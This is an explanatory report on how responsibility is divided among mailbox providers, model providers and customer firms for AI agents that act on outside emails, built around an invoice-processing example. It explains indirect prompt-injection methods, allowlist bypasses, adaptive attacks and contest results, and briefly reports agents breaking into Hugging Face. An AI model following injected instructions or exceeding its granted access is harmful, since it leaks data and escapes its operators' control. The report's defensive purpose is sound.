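# How Providers and Customers Divide Responsibility for AI Agents That Act on Outside Messages

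## How a message-reading agent works and who controls each part

An AI agent is software in which a language model, a program trained to continue text, chooses actions and carries them out through tools that might look up a record, file a document or send an email. Companies now give agents their own mailboxes so they can answer sales enquiries, sort complaints or arrange meetings. These agents act on external messages, which are emails, form entries, chats or invitations written by someone outside the organisation using the agent. Anyone who knows the agent's address can send text to the model, and some of that text can change what the agent does next.

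The provider is the company that builds and runs the agent service or the mailbox service. If the model comes from another company, that company is the model provider. The customer is the organisation that configures the service and uses the agent (EU law calls it the deployer). An outsider is a person or firm that has no contract covering the agent but is affected by what it does.

The running example is a firm's agent that reads supplier invoices in one inbox, looks up the matching orders and replies to confirm or query the amount. The firm picked the inbox and the client, the program that runs the model and connects it to the inbox and the order records. It also wrote the agent instructions (the standing text that sets the agent's task and limits) and drew up a recipient allowlist, the only addresses or domains the agent may send to. A mailbox provider runs the mail service, and a third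 company supplies the model. The suppliers are outsiders who have contracts to sell the firm parts but none that cover its agent.

### One invoice, from arrival to reply

When a supplier emails an invoice, its mail server looks up the receiving firm's domain in the internet's public directory of names, where the firm has published a record directing its mail to its mailbox provider. According to *Agent Accounts*, documentation from Nylas, which sells mailboxes for agents, the provider then compares the sender's address or domain with a block list the customer has chosen, and refuses any matching message without storing it. Next, a spam filter checks whether the sending server was authorized to use the domain it claims and whether it appears on public blocklists. Because these checks concern who sent the message, they are unlikely to catch an instruction buried in an otherwise ordinary invoice,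 especially one sent from a real supplier's hijacked account.

The provider stores the message, attaches it to its conversation thread and notifies the client. According to Nylas' *How Agent Account mailboxes work*, the notice typically arrives within seconds, though the client can also check for new mail at intervals. Nylas advises customers to have the client fetch the whole thread before the agent answers, so that the agent does not repeat or contradict itself. This is sensible, but it means that an agent handling a supplier's invoice today also reads whatever the supplier wrote in that thread last month.

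The client then assembles the model's context, which is the text the model works from. It contains the agent instructions, a description of each tool, the email thread and the results of any earlier steps. The client sends all of it to the model provider, so the model receives the supplier's words and the firm's instructions in the same input.

What comes back is a request. "The model never runs anything on its own," Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains of that company's Claude models. The model produces a structured message that names a tool and fills in the details, in this case the order lookup and an order number. The client runs the lookup, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which may then ask to send an email to a given address with a given text. The loop continues until the model stops asking for tools. (Anthropic runs a few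 tools, such as web search, on its own servers. Here the firm's client handles both.)

The client passes the reply to the mailbox provider, which sends it. Nylas first checks that the customer has verified the sending domain, that no outbound rule forbids the message and that the account is within its sending limits. If the message passes, Nylas signs it cryptographically as coming from the customer's domain, delivers it and reports whether it arrived, bounced or drew a spam complaint.

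Ordinary code can block an outgoing email at two points after the model requests it, first in the client and then at the mailbox provider. A limit at either point is enforced outside the model, so it applies no matter what a piece of text has persuaded the model to attempt. Nylas recommends this division to its customers, with the model proposing actions and fixed code determining which ones go ahead.

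### Why the model cannot keep data and instructions apart

Older software had a version of this problem and largely solved it. For years, attackers could type commands in SQL, the language programs use to query databases, into a web form and have the database execute them. Developers fixed this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database engine never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting the same fix here, because a language model has no separate slot for data. It only predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the text so far. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix the problem completely.

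Developers try to mark the difference by wrapping emails in labels, or by telling the model that everything between two markers is material to analyse, not obey. Model providers also train models to make this distinction. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that gives each instruction a level of authority, and OpenAI instructs its models to prioritise instructions by that level. This helps, but it is a learned behaviour. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes labels and delimiters as useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary.

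*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some direct evidence of what happens to the labels inside a model. The researchers built "role probes", small classifiers that read a model's internal states and estimate whose words the model takes a passage to be. They trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in different labels, so that only the label could make a difference, and then gave the models text whose style and label disagreed. In one model, style had more influence than the label. Text that sounded like a user but was labeled as tool output, which is how an email would normally reach an agent, scored about 88% as user text and 9% as tool output. The researchers also made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak data, which succeeded far more often where the probes had measured more confusion.

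The probes need access to a model's internals, so they cannot show how closed commercial models represent the same text. Not every attack works, even without a boundary. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, most models ignored plainly worded injected commands nearly every time. But the customer still lacks the kind of guarantee a database engine can give.

Prompt injection is text that exploits this gap to make a model follow an instruction its user did not give. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, distinguishes two routes. In direct injection, someone types the malicious text into the system to override the instructions its developer or customer wrote. In indirect injection, the text sits in content that the agent retrieves, such as a web page, a document or an email. The invoice agent mainly faces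 indirect injection, in which the attacker needs no login or access to the firm's systems.

People don't always use these terms as defined above. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says that he coined "prompt injection" for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. He uses "jailbreaking" for directly tricking a model into saying something embarrassing. He worries that developers who confuse the two will dismiss injection as an embarrassment for the model company that doesn't concern them. It does concern a firm that has connected a model to its order records.

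### What an attacker needs

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule of thumb that injection can lead to data theft when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send data out. An attacker can then write an instruction that makes the agent fetch the private data and send it to them. The invoice agent meets all three conditions because it can read order records and past correspondence, receives invoices from other people, and sends replies.

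This is hard to avoid with email, because access to an ordinary mailbox creates all of the conditions at once. *Agentic Email* (2026), an essay on the software-design site martinfowler.com, notes that many services reset passwords by email, so an agent with full access to someone's main inbox could hand over that person's other accounts as well. The essay also describes one person's workaround, in which the agent can read mail but has no internet connection, and saves its draft replies in a plain text file for a human to review. This is safer but much less useful. The invoice firm has chosen a milder restriction by giving its agent a separate inbox, where password resets are less likely to arrive.

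To weaken the combination for an email agent, the Frontier Model Forum suggests processing mail only from trusted senders, narrowing what the agent can read in the inbox, or allowing it to send only to approved recipients. In the invoice example, the firm chooses each of these settings. Willison argues that vendors can do nothing to protect people once they start combining tools themselves. That seems too strong when data can leave only through a mailbox provider, since the provider can refuse to send a message whatever the client requests. But the provider does not know who the firm's suppliers are, so it needs a list from the firm to check a legitimate-looking address against.

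The trifecta also covers only data theft. An injected instruction could make the agent confirm an inflated invoice to an allowlisted supplier without any secret leaving the firm. Nylas concedes that the recipient-checking code it recommends cannot detect when a valid recipient is getting a harmful message.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a much older problem that explains why the agent has the power to do damage. In the 1970s, Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, had a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run. Staff had given the compiler permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write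 there and let it overwrite the billing records.

The user had no right to access that file but didn't need one, because the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and could not indicate which it was using for each task. A program in this position is called a confused deputy. The invoice agent is also one, since the firm's authority lets it read orders and send mail, while a stranger's text can influence which orders it reads and which address it sends mail to.

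On the question of blame, Hardy answers that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when someone granted the compiler an extra permission. An agent can go wrong in the same way. A firm that runs a harmless invoice-sorting agent for a year and then adds a "send" tool lets an attacker do more with a malicious invoice, even though the model, the client and the mail service have not changed.

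Hardy could repair his system by making the compiler present a specific authority for each file. David C doubts that a language model, which he calls "inherently confusable", can be repaired as cleanly. He prefers that a model's privileges drop to those of a party while it processes that party's text, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A firm would not let an unknown supplier browse its order records, so under this rule the agent should not be able to browse them while it reads that supplier's email.

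### Who can change each part, and who can see it fail

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), tools, and the environment in which it runs. It warns that a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool can undermine a well-trained model. The table below divides the invoice agent into smaller parts because they have different owners.

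| Component | Who can change it | Who can see it fail |
|---|---|---|
| External message | Whoever writes it | The firm, if a person reads the mail |
| Block rules and spam filter | The firm sets the rules; the mailbox provider builds the filter | The mailbox provider, from its logs; the firm, from what reaches the inbox |
| Client | The firm, by choosing or configuring it; its developer | The firm, if the client keeps logs |
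| Agent instructions | The firm | The firm, from the agent's behaviour; the model provider receives the text but may not know what the firm intended |
| Model | The model provider; the firm can only switch to another | The firm and the model provider, from the text going in and the request coming out |
| Tools and order records | The firm | The firm; the model provider sees only the requests and the results the client returns |
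| Recipient allowlist | The firm writes it; the client or the mailbox provider enforces it | The firm and whoever enforces it, by comparing sent mail with the list |
| Sending service | The mailbox provider | The mailbox provider; the firm, through delivery reports; the recipient |

The firm appears in nearly every row because it made so many of the choices, but it may not notice a failure. If the agent emails the wrong attachment to a permitted address, the mailbox provider reports a successful delivery and no technical signal shows an error. The first person to spot the mistake may be the supplier who opens the email.

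No one else can easily work out what happened either. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) describes an "observability gap" in which the model provider sees the calls to its model and the account behind them but not the agent's actions in the world, while the injured party sees those actions but not the account. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face detected the attack and OpenAI separately noticed odd behaviour in its own evaluation. No one knew whose agents they were until the two investigations came together. Email is easier to trace because every message carries the firm's signed domain, so an aggrieved supplier knows whom to contact. However, the supplier still cannot tell whether the fault lay in the client, the model or the allowlist.

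### Three questions inside "who is responsible?"

Suppose an agent follows an instruction in an email from someone posing as a supplier, and sends another supplier's prices to an address that an overly broad allowlist permits. Who is responsible?

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses of responsibility, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. An actor may be a cause of an event, may have duties that come with its role, may be legally liable, or may be morally responsible. Under the paper's test, something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The fake email, the model that followed it, the access to prices and the loose allowlist all meet this test. Because the attacker, the model provider and the firm each contributed a cause, causation alone does little to divide responsibility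 among them.

The firm can prevent the harm by tightening the allowlist or removing the agent's access to the price records. The model provider can make a model less likely to obey the text, but Anthropic says its own safeguards are "not a guarantee". The mailbox provider can stop the email only if somebody has told it which recipients to refuse.

Accountability is the separate duty to make sure a control works and to explain any failure. It belongs to whoever took on the control, and two parties can each take on part of the same one. The firm is accountable for which names are on the allowlist, and if the mailbox provider enforces the list, the provider is accountable for any bug in that enforcement. Porter and colleagues propose that a duty should be clearly stated and achievable by the party who holds it. "Refuse every recipient who is not on this list" meets that standard, but "Make sure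 the model never follows a malicious email" does not, because no one in the example, including the model provider, can guarantee it.

Liability, the legal duty to pay for or repair a harm, can fall on a different party. It usually requires some causal contribution, but *What's my role?* (2024) notes that the law can hold one party vicariously responsible for another's act even if the first party did not help cause it. Suppose the allowlist had been perfect and the provider's bug let the email out. The firm could not have stopped that email, and the provider is accountable for the bug. The supplier whose prices leaked might still have a claim against the firm, because the firm chose to let an agent handle its correspondence. Whether the claim succeeds depends on the law and the facts, and whether the firm can recover the money from its provider depends on their contract.

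People who write about agents tend not to distinguish these three senses of responsibility. *Agentic Email* concludes that anyone who uses such an agent must "bear some responsibility for the consequences", which could mean any of the three. When the Frontier Model Forum calls agent security a "shared responsibility", it lists tasks for developers, deployers, toolmakers and users, so it mostly means prevention. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, as *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises it, expresses the different senses as questions, including whose duty it was to do something and who will be liable. A firm could usefully ask its software suppliers those questions before it switches the agent on.

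Duties can also go unmet when several companies are involved. *What's my role?* lists the ways this happens: nobody holds the duty, two parties both hold it, or nobody told the party that holds it. The first could easily happen with the invoice agent. The firm assumes that the mailbox provider's filter screens out malicious instructions, but the provider built that filter to check senders and expects the client to handle the rest. The client's developer, in turn, relies on the model to resist malicious instructions.

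## Agent mailboxes and what a recipient allowlist can stop

The invoice firm assumed that its mailbox provider would stop a malicious email from doing harm. Nylas warns customers not to make that assumption about outgoing mail. An agent may write to the wrong person because the model invented an address, copied one from a forwarded thread that an attacker had written, or replied to a whole distribution list. Nylas says that none of these errors is "a Nylas problem to solve". Its service sends whatever the customer's code submits, so the customer should check the recipients first.

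Nylas does run some checks of its own, though. It introduced rules for outgoing mail in April 2026 and announced in June that they were out of beta (Nylas, 2026). Other agent-mailbox services divide responsibility differently. Their documentation is good evidence of what a firm can switch on, but not of how well it works.

### Checks on the provider's servers

The bluntest control is to withhold the tool. Many clients reach Nylas through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI to outside tools, and Nylas offers 38 tools this way. When someone at the firm signs in, they pick up to five accounts and grant read-only or read-and-write access, or set access separately for email, calendar, contacts and meeting notes. Nylas checks every request against those choices, so an agent with read-only access to email can't send messages, even if it tries to follow instructions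 in the invoice.

Nylas' *Prevent prompt injection in email agents* suggests a middle course, in which the agent can write drafts but has no tool for sending them. A person can then delete a bad draft with one click. Nylas says that 80% of useful email work needs no sending, but gives no source. The invoice agent's work is in the other 20%, unless the firm is happy for a clerk to send every reply.

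If the agent must send email, the firm can add an outbound block rule, which stops any message with a matching recipient. According to Nylas' *Policies, Rules, and Lists*, the rule checks the To, CC and BCC fields and the envelope, the delivery instructions that mail servers exchange and readers never see. An attacker therefore can't get around the rule by persuading the agent to blind-copy a blocked address. If a fault prevents Nylas from evaluating a block rule, it refuses the message (engineers call this failing closed) and tells the client to try again. Nylas also records the recipients it considered and the rule that matched, which could later help the firm work out whose control failed.

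All of this is optional. A firm that sets no rules gets no recipient check, and its agent can send as many messages as the billing plan allows. Nylas's documentation is also inconsistent about which agents a rule covers. According to the reference page, a rule does nothing until the firm attaches it to a workspace, which is a group of agent accounts. According to a separate guide, outbound rules apply across the whole application, so a firm with several agents should send a test message from each.

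Block rules suit addresses that the firm can name in advance, such as a competitor's. But an attacker will probably use an address the firm has never seen, so the firm wants to refuse everyone except its suppliers. Nylas' *Outbound restrictions for Agent Accounts* (2026) advertises the rules for this purpose too, but the documented details make it doubtful that they can do this. Nylas has no "not in this list" condition, only "is not", which holds when no recipient of the message matches the value.

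Suppose the firm blocks any message whose recipient domain "is not" that of Harlow, a supplier. Nylas will refuse a message addressed only to a stranger. But if the message goes to Harlow with the stranger in BCC, the condition no longer holds because one recipient matches, and both get the email. Adding a condition for each of the firm's other suppliers doesn't fix this. If the rule blocks a message only when all its conditions hold, the stranger still gets the email whenever a genuine supplier is also a recipient. If any one condition is enough, the rule blocks mail to Harlow unless every other supplier is copied in. This analysis is based on Nylas' definitions, not a test of its service, so a firm relying on such a rule should try it with both approved and unapproved recipients on the same message.

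AgentMail, a competing service, sells an actual allowlist. According to its *How do I set up allowlists and blocklists?*, once the list has an entry, the service refuses mail to any address that doesn't match one. This covers replies, forwards and saved drafts as well as new messages. The firm still has to fill in the list, because an empty one restricts nobody, and it can also override its own restrictions. According to AgentMail's *Lists*, the service checks the lists for an individual inbox first and ignores the organisation-wide ones if it finds a match. If head office blocks a domain but the accounts team allows it for the invoice inbox, that inbox can still send mail to the domain.

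Sending caps limit how many messages an agent sends, but not who receives them. Nylas enforces a daily cap on each account if the firm sets one, and uses 200 messages a day in its example. It has no account-level hourly cap, so it advises customers to write their own, starting at 50 messages an hour, because a runaway agent could use up the daily allowance within minutes. A cap would stop an attacker from using the invoice agent to send bulk spam from the firm's domain, but it wouldn't stop the agent from sending a price list in a single email.

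### Checks in the firm's own code

Nylas mainly recommends that customers build the allowlist themselves. It supplies sample code for a "send wrapper" that sits between the model and the sending service. The model proposes a message, and the wrapper checks the domain of every To, CC and BCC address against a short approved set. If any address fails, the wrapper rejects the whole message. Because it checks each address separately, it avoids the gap in the "is not" rule. An empty set blocks everything, the reverse of AgentMail's behavior.

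Customers also need to check sample code. Nylas's prompt-injection guide tells them to reject every unapproved To, CC and BCC address, but the code below that advice checks only the To field. If a firm used the code unchanged, its agent could still email unapproved CC and BCC addresses, and the firm would be responsible for the mistake.

Zoho, which sells business software, argues in *The security model for AI agent email* (2026) that limits on where data can go belong in the network infrastructure, because a sophisticated enough injection can override the application's own logic as well as the prompt. That reason seems wrong as stated. Text in an invoice can change the model's output, but it can't change the code that compares a recipient's address with an allowlist.

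The agent might bypass the allowlist check if it has another way to send. Nylas' *Connect mail clients to an Agent Account* describes one such route. Once the firm sets a password for mail programs such as Outlook, they can send from the agent's mailbox without going through the wrapper. Nylas says these messages leave by the same outbound path as the rest, so its block rules presumably still apply. Zoho is right to the extent that a check in the firm's code protects only the messages sent through that code.

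A limit written in the agent instructions is much weaker than the same limit in either kind of code. The model may follow text in the invoice instead of the instruction to "reply only to approved suppliers", but the wrapper applies that limit after the model has made its request.

Vendors are not consistent about this. Nylas' *Security for AI agents* tells customers to enforce an agent's boundaries in its system prompt (the agent instructions) and by enabling only the tools it needs, while the prompt-injection guide warns that injected text can override a prompt. Deepak's *MCP-native email* describes a service called mails.ai and offers sample instructions that tell the agent to check a reply's "injection score" before acting, but nothing in the sample forces the agent to check. The service also gives the agent a tool for overriding the list of addresses the service normally refuses to mail,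 provided the request includes a written attestation of at least 20 characters. Code enforces that requirement, but a language model can easily meet it.

| Control | Who supplies it | Who sets it | Enforced outside the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted tools | The mailbox provider or the client | The firm | Yes, if the provider checks permissions on each request |
| Outbound block rule | Nylas | The firm | Yes, on Nylas' servers |
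| Send allowlist | AgentMail | The firm | Yes, on AgentMail's servers |
| Allowlist in a send wrapper | The firm, perhaps from sample code | The firm | Yes, for messages that pass through the wrapper |
| Recipients taken from the thread | The firm, in its wrapper | The firm writes the code; the sender's message supplies the address | Yes, but an outsider may choose the address |
| Daily sending cap | Nylas | The firm | Yes, on Nylas' servers |
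| Hourly sending cap | The firm | The firm | Yes, in the firm's code |
| Human approval | The firm or the client's developer | The firm | Only if code holds the message until a person answers |
| Limit in the agent instructions | The firm | The firm | No |

### What the invoice firm's list lets through

Say the firm has three suppliers and writes an allowlist with an entry for each. Two entries are exact addresses, accounts@harlow.example and billing@northgate.example. The third supplier, Penrose, is a one-person workshop that uses a public email service, so the firm enters the service's whole domain, postbox.example. The wrapper checks every recipient against these entries.

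If an invoice contains hidden text that leads the model to try to email the firm's order history to an address unknown to the firm, the wrapper finds no match on the allowlist and blocks the email. The same check catches an address that the model made up. This protection is valuable because emailing data to a new address is the most obvious way to steal it.

The Penrose entry is unsafe, however, because anyone can open an account at postbox.example and the wrapper will treat it as an approved supplier. The firm can fix this by listing the exact address, an option Nylas mentions, though its sample code uses whole domains. Exact addresses take more upkeep, since the agent can't answer a supplier's new clerk until someone adds them. Even a company's private domain can be too broad, because a message meant for Harlow's accounts department might go to its sales team. To catch messages addressed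 to the wrong person at an approved domain, Nylas recommends a trial of at least 14 days in which the agent chooses recipients and the wrapper logs them without sending. Entries can also become unsafe over time. In the ForcedLeak flaw, a domain on Salesforce's trusted list had expired and an outsider could buy it.

Suppose a criminal has broken into Northgate's real billing mailbox and sends an invoice whose text gets the agent to include Harlow's prices in its reply. The reply goes to billing@northgate.example, which is on the allowlist, and the criminal reads it there. A dishonest Northgate employee could do the same without breaking in. No address check can stop either leak, because the address is correct. The firm could stop them by denying the agent access to Harlow's records while it handles Northgate's mail, or with data-flow tracking, which follows where information came from and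 limits where it may go.

Replies raise a different problem, because the recipient may come from the message itself. Nylas advises customers to take a reply's recipients from the original email's "from" and "reply-to" fields instead of from the model, so that an injected instruction can't add a new address. This works against text that tries to add a third party to a genuine supplier's thread. But if the attacker started the thread, the attacker is the permitted recipient. The sender also sets the reply-to field, so a message can direct the reply to an address other than the one it came from.

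The solution is to take the address from the thread and check it against the allowlist. In Nylas's guide to sending without human review, the code takes the incoming sender's address and stops if it isn't on the list. Restricting the agent to replies is not a substitute, because Nylas defines a reply as any message with the technical markers of an existing thread, whoever the recipients are.

Some agents can't use a fixed recipient list because their job is to answer strangers. In *Cloudflare Email Service*, Gauvin and Falcão include code for a support agent that answers whoever wrote in. They also say that agents on the internet company Cloudflare's platform could previously send only immediate replies or mail to members of the customer's own account, and that this "constraint is gone". Removing this provider-imposed limit made the product more useful and left customers to decide who their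 agents may write to. For sales agents that contact any prospect, Nylas advises dropping the domain check and relying on caps, human approval and monitoring for unusual recipients, which are weaker protections.

The allowlist also doesn't stop the agent from emailing a permitted supplier to confirm an inflated invoice, for example if Harlow bills £9,000 for a £6,000 order. Checking the invoice against the order record might catch this, but only if the firm's code runs the check and the model can't skip it. Nylas advises against autonomous sending for anything that commits a company financially, and Zoho includes invoice approvals among the actions that need a person's sign-off. By that standard, the firm should let its agent query invoices unsupervised but require a person to approve any confirmation.

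The Nylas connection that lets an agent read mail can also let it create calendar events, and an invitation to an outside guest could carry the same text as an email. Nylas describes its outbound rules as checks on email, so the firm shouldn't expect them to examine invitations. If the invoice agent has no reason to arrange meetings, the firm should turn off its calendar access.

### When the firm brings its own client

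The firm may use an off-the-shelf client, such as Claude Code, ChatGPT or Cursor, instead of its own program to send messages. If it connects that client directly to Nylas' MCP server, the client can call the sending tool without going through the allowlist in the firm's code. Unless the firm installs a wrapper between the client and the server, only the checks on Nylas' servers apply.

The mailbox provider also can't see most of what might go wrong. It receives requests to read and send mail, but it doesn't know which model produced them, what instructions the agent was given, or whether the client can also browse the web and run commands. Deepak says mails.ai never sees a customer's client configuration, or any of the agent's tool calls beyond those that reach its own service. This is good for privacy, but it also means a provider that blocks a suspicious email can't stop the client from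 posting the same data to a website, and may never learn that it happened.

Nylas' confirmation step for MCP clients relies heavily on the client. According to Nylas, an agent must call a confirmation tool before it can send an email. The server combines the recipients, subject and body with a secret value to compute a hash, a short code that changes if any of the content changes, and returns it to the agent. The agent must include this hash in its request to send the email. The server then recalculates the hash and refuses the message if the two differ. Between the two calls, the client is supposed to show the user a preview and wait for them to type "Yes, send this message".

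The server can verify that the agent asked for a confirmation and that nobody altered the message afterwards, but not that a person saw the preview, because the hash goes to the agent. Nylas calls this "mandatory human confirmation", but only the order of the calls is mandatory. Nylas also offers API keys for agents that run unattended, and those keys give access to the sending tools, so such an agent can presumably request the hash and use it straight away.

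MCP lets a server send a question to the client in the middle of a request. When Nylas tried this with Postman, Cursor and Claude Desktop, all three froze, with the server and client each waiting for the other, and Nylas gave up on it. Nylas says that in Claude Code, users will always see a confirmation before an email goes out. That may well be true, but it depends on the client, so a firm that switches to another has to check again. The broader claim in Nylas' *Give your AI agent real email and calendar context*, that a mistake "stops at the confirmation step", holds only when the client requires a person to confirm.

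The client usually also holds the key to the mailbox service. Nylas' sample commands use the same kind of key to send mail and to create rules, so an agent that obtained a broad key and could run commands might be able to remove the rules meant to restrain it. Nylas now recommends keys with limited permissions for agents in production. AgentMail has separate permissions for sending mail and for adding or deleting list entries, and an agent needs only permission to send. This safeguard depends on the provider offering a narrower key and the firm choosing it.

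### How human approval weakens with use

For most of the gaps above, vendors recommend having a person approve the risky messages. But people get used to approving things and stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. The best data on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, which by default asked users for approval before running commands or changing files.

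Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared users with different amounts of experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that users reach this higher level at roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

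Anthropic concludes that these users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong, so they haven't necessarily given up on oversight. Some may also just have been setting up the product the way they preferred. Anthropic's reading is reasonable for programming, where a person can often stop the agent and undo a bad change. It fits email poorly, because the supplier may have read a bad message by the time someone notices it.

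The same study covered nearly a million tool calls from Anthropic's business customers. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are estimates, because Claude classified the calls from single requests. The 0.8% figure is less reassuring for the invoice firm, because its agent's main job is emailing customers, which is Anthropic's own example of an irreversible action.

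In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The results of a test Anthropic ran are more worrying. Hyrax, a software vendor, reported on its blog that human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

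Anthropic had an interest in these results because it was using them to justify replacing manual approval with its own classifier. The testers were also judging computer commands, which are harder to read than a reply about an invoice. Still, difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a drop from 17% to 5% within a session. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with about 3% of individual prompts, which suggests that they pay attention when the decision seems worth their time.

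This is a reason for the invoice firm to use fewer and better approvals. If the agent sends 200 replies a day and a clerk must approve each one, the clerk will get past the fiftieth well before the end of the day. Nylas suggests reserving approval for the riskiest 5 to 10% of actions, which would leave the clerk 10 to 20 replies a day. Ordinary code should select these, such as every reply that confirms an amount, because a model misled by an invoice may not flag its own reply as risky.

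The clerk also needs to see enough to make a decision. Zoho warns that people will rubber-stamp requests if they have to reconstruct the context in a separate system. The preview that Nylas specifies for MCP clients shows the recipients, the subject and only the first 200 characters of the body, so the clerk would not see a leaked price list further down. An inflated amount could look normal even in the first line, unless the firm's software displays the original order beside it.

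## What tests of prompt-injection resistance show

The allowlist, the send wrapper and the clerk's approvals all exist because the model might follow a stranger's instructions. If it hardly ever did, the invoice firm could relax most of them. Model providers now publish attack success rates, the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal, and some seem low enough to suggest this. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic reported a rate of only 0.2% for single attempts against its Claude Opus 5 model. But a single model's rate can go from under 1% to over 90% when the test changes.

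### A public contest to hijack an email assistant

Between December 2024 and April 2025, Microsoft and several partners ran a contest that resembled the invoice firm's situation. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) report that 839 people submitted 461,640 emails to a simulated assistant that could read an inbox and send mail. To win, an entrant had to get an email into the model's context and past the defences, and make the assistant send a specific message that its user had never requested. At the last of four levels, the message had to contain a confidential profit forecast from another email. Entrants knew which defences they faced and which steps had worked, but never saw what the assistant wrote.

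In the first phase, about 3,000 of 371,000 submissions succeeded (less than 1%). Success rates were much higher when counted by team. At the fourth level, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the model, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat a text classifier of the kind Microsoft uses in production. About 32% beat a second language model that judged each email, and 17% beat all the defences combined. The team figures are more relevant to a firm with a public email address, because a criminal can keep sending emails until one works. Teams that beat the text classifier failed 89 times on average before succeeding, compared with 506 times for the judge model, though these numbers varied enormously between teams.

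For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences, and nobody beat GPT-4o-mini when all of them were switched on. This is encouraging for layered defences, but the phase lasted only five weeks, and the organisers changed so many things at once that nobody can tell which change helped.

Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed contest emails on other models. GPT-5 made an unauthorised tool call in 22.8% of cases, compared with at most 0.2% on earlier agent benchmarks, which mostly used template attacks. Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injection, did so in 32%. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on techniques from the contest, without revising any that failed. Only 10 of these (2%) worked on GPT-5.2.

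### Attackers who study the defence

A fixed test replays a list of known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows something about the defence and revises each attempt after seeing how the last one did. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, some meant to stop prompt injection and others meant to stop jailbreaks. The research team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

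One method was an automated search in which a language model proposed attack texts, software scored them, and the model revised the best ones. Two of the defences relied on wording alone. One marked which text to trust, and the other repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks beat them as little as 1% of the time, but the search beat both more than 95% of the time. Against SecAlign, another defence, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the search. The search also beat three of the four separate detection filters more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time.

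These attackers had advantages that a criminal emailing the invoice agent would lack. Nasr and colleagues assumed the attackers had a lot of computing power, and in the filter tests the search used the filter's confidence score after each attempt. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They also warn against comparing defences by these numbers, because the tests differed.

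Limited access may not protect the firm for long, though. More than 500 people took part in a related contest, some with little information about the system they were attacking. On a subset of the scenarios, they collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The paper concludes that a failed attack never proves a defence secure, only that a particular attacker didn't break it with a particular amount of effort.

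### Emails that differ in one clause

Many successful contest emails read like ordinary work messages, so it isn't obvious what a filter should look for. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, May 2026) studies this with 4,200 email scenarios. Each has two versions of the same business email that differ in a single clause. In one pair, a colleague sends a supplier agreement that is ready for sign-off. One version says company policy has already authorised the recipient's email assistant to send acknowledgements, while the other says only that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version contains the usual warning signs, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions.

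The researchers ran all 8,400 emails through Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, two Meta classifiers that look for signs of injection. They measured the results by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a classifier gives a random email with the false claim a higher injection score than a random email without it. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Prompt Guard 2 got 0.59. The older Prompt Guard got 0.43, which means it was slightly more likely to give the higher score to the harmless email than to the one with the false claim.

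This result is less surprising than it sounds, because a language model wrote the emails under instructions to avoid the phrases such classifiers learn to detect, and both classifiers come from the same company. The two clauses mean different things, so a classifier trained on similar pairs might learn to distinguish them. But it still couldn't tell whether the claimed authorisation was genuine, because the email doesn't contain the information needed to determine that.

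Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's main argument draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, who it is about, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it may pass. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same test to an agent's actions, but replace the last condition with what the user delegated. For example, an email asking for a confirmation may be routine if the user told the agent to send confirmations, but an attack if the user asked only for a summary.

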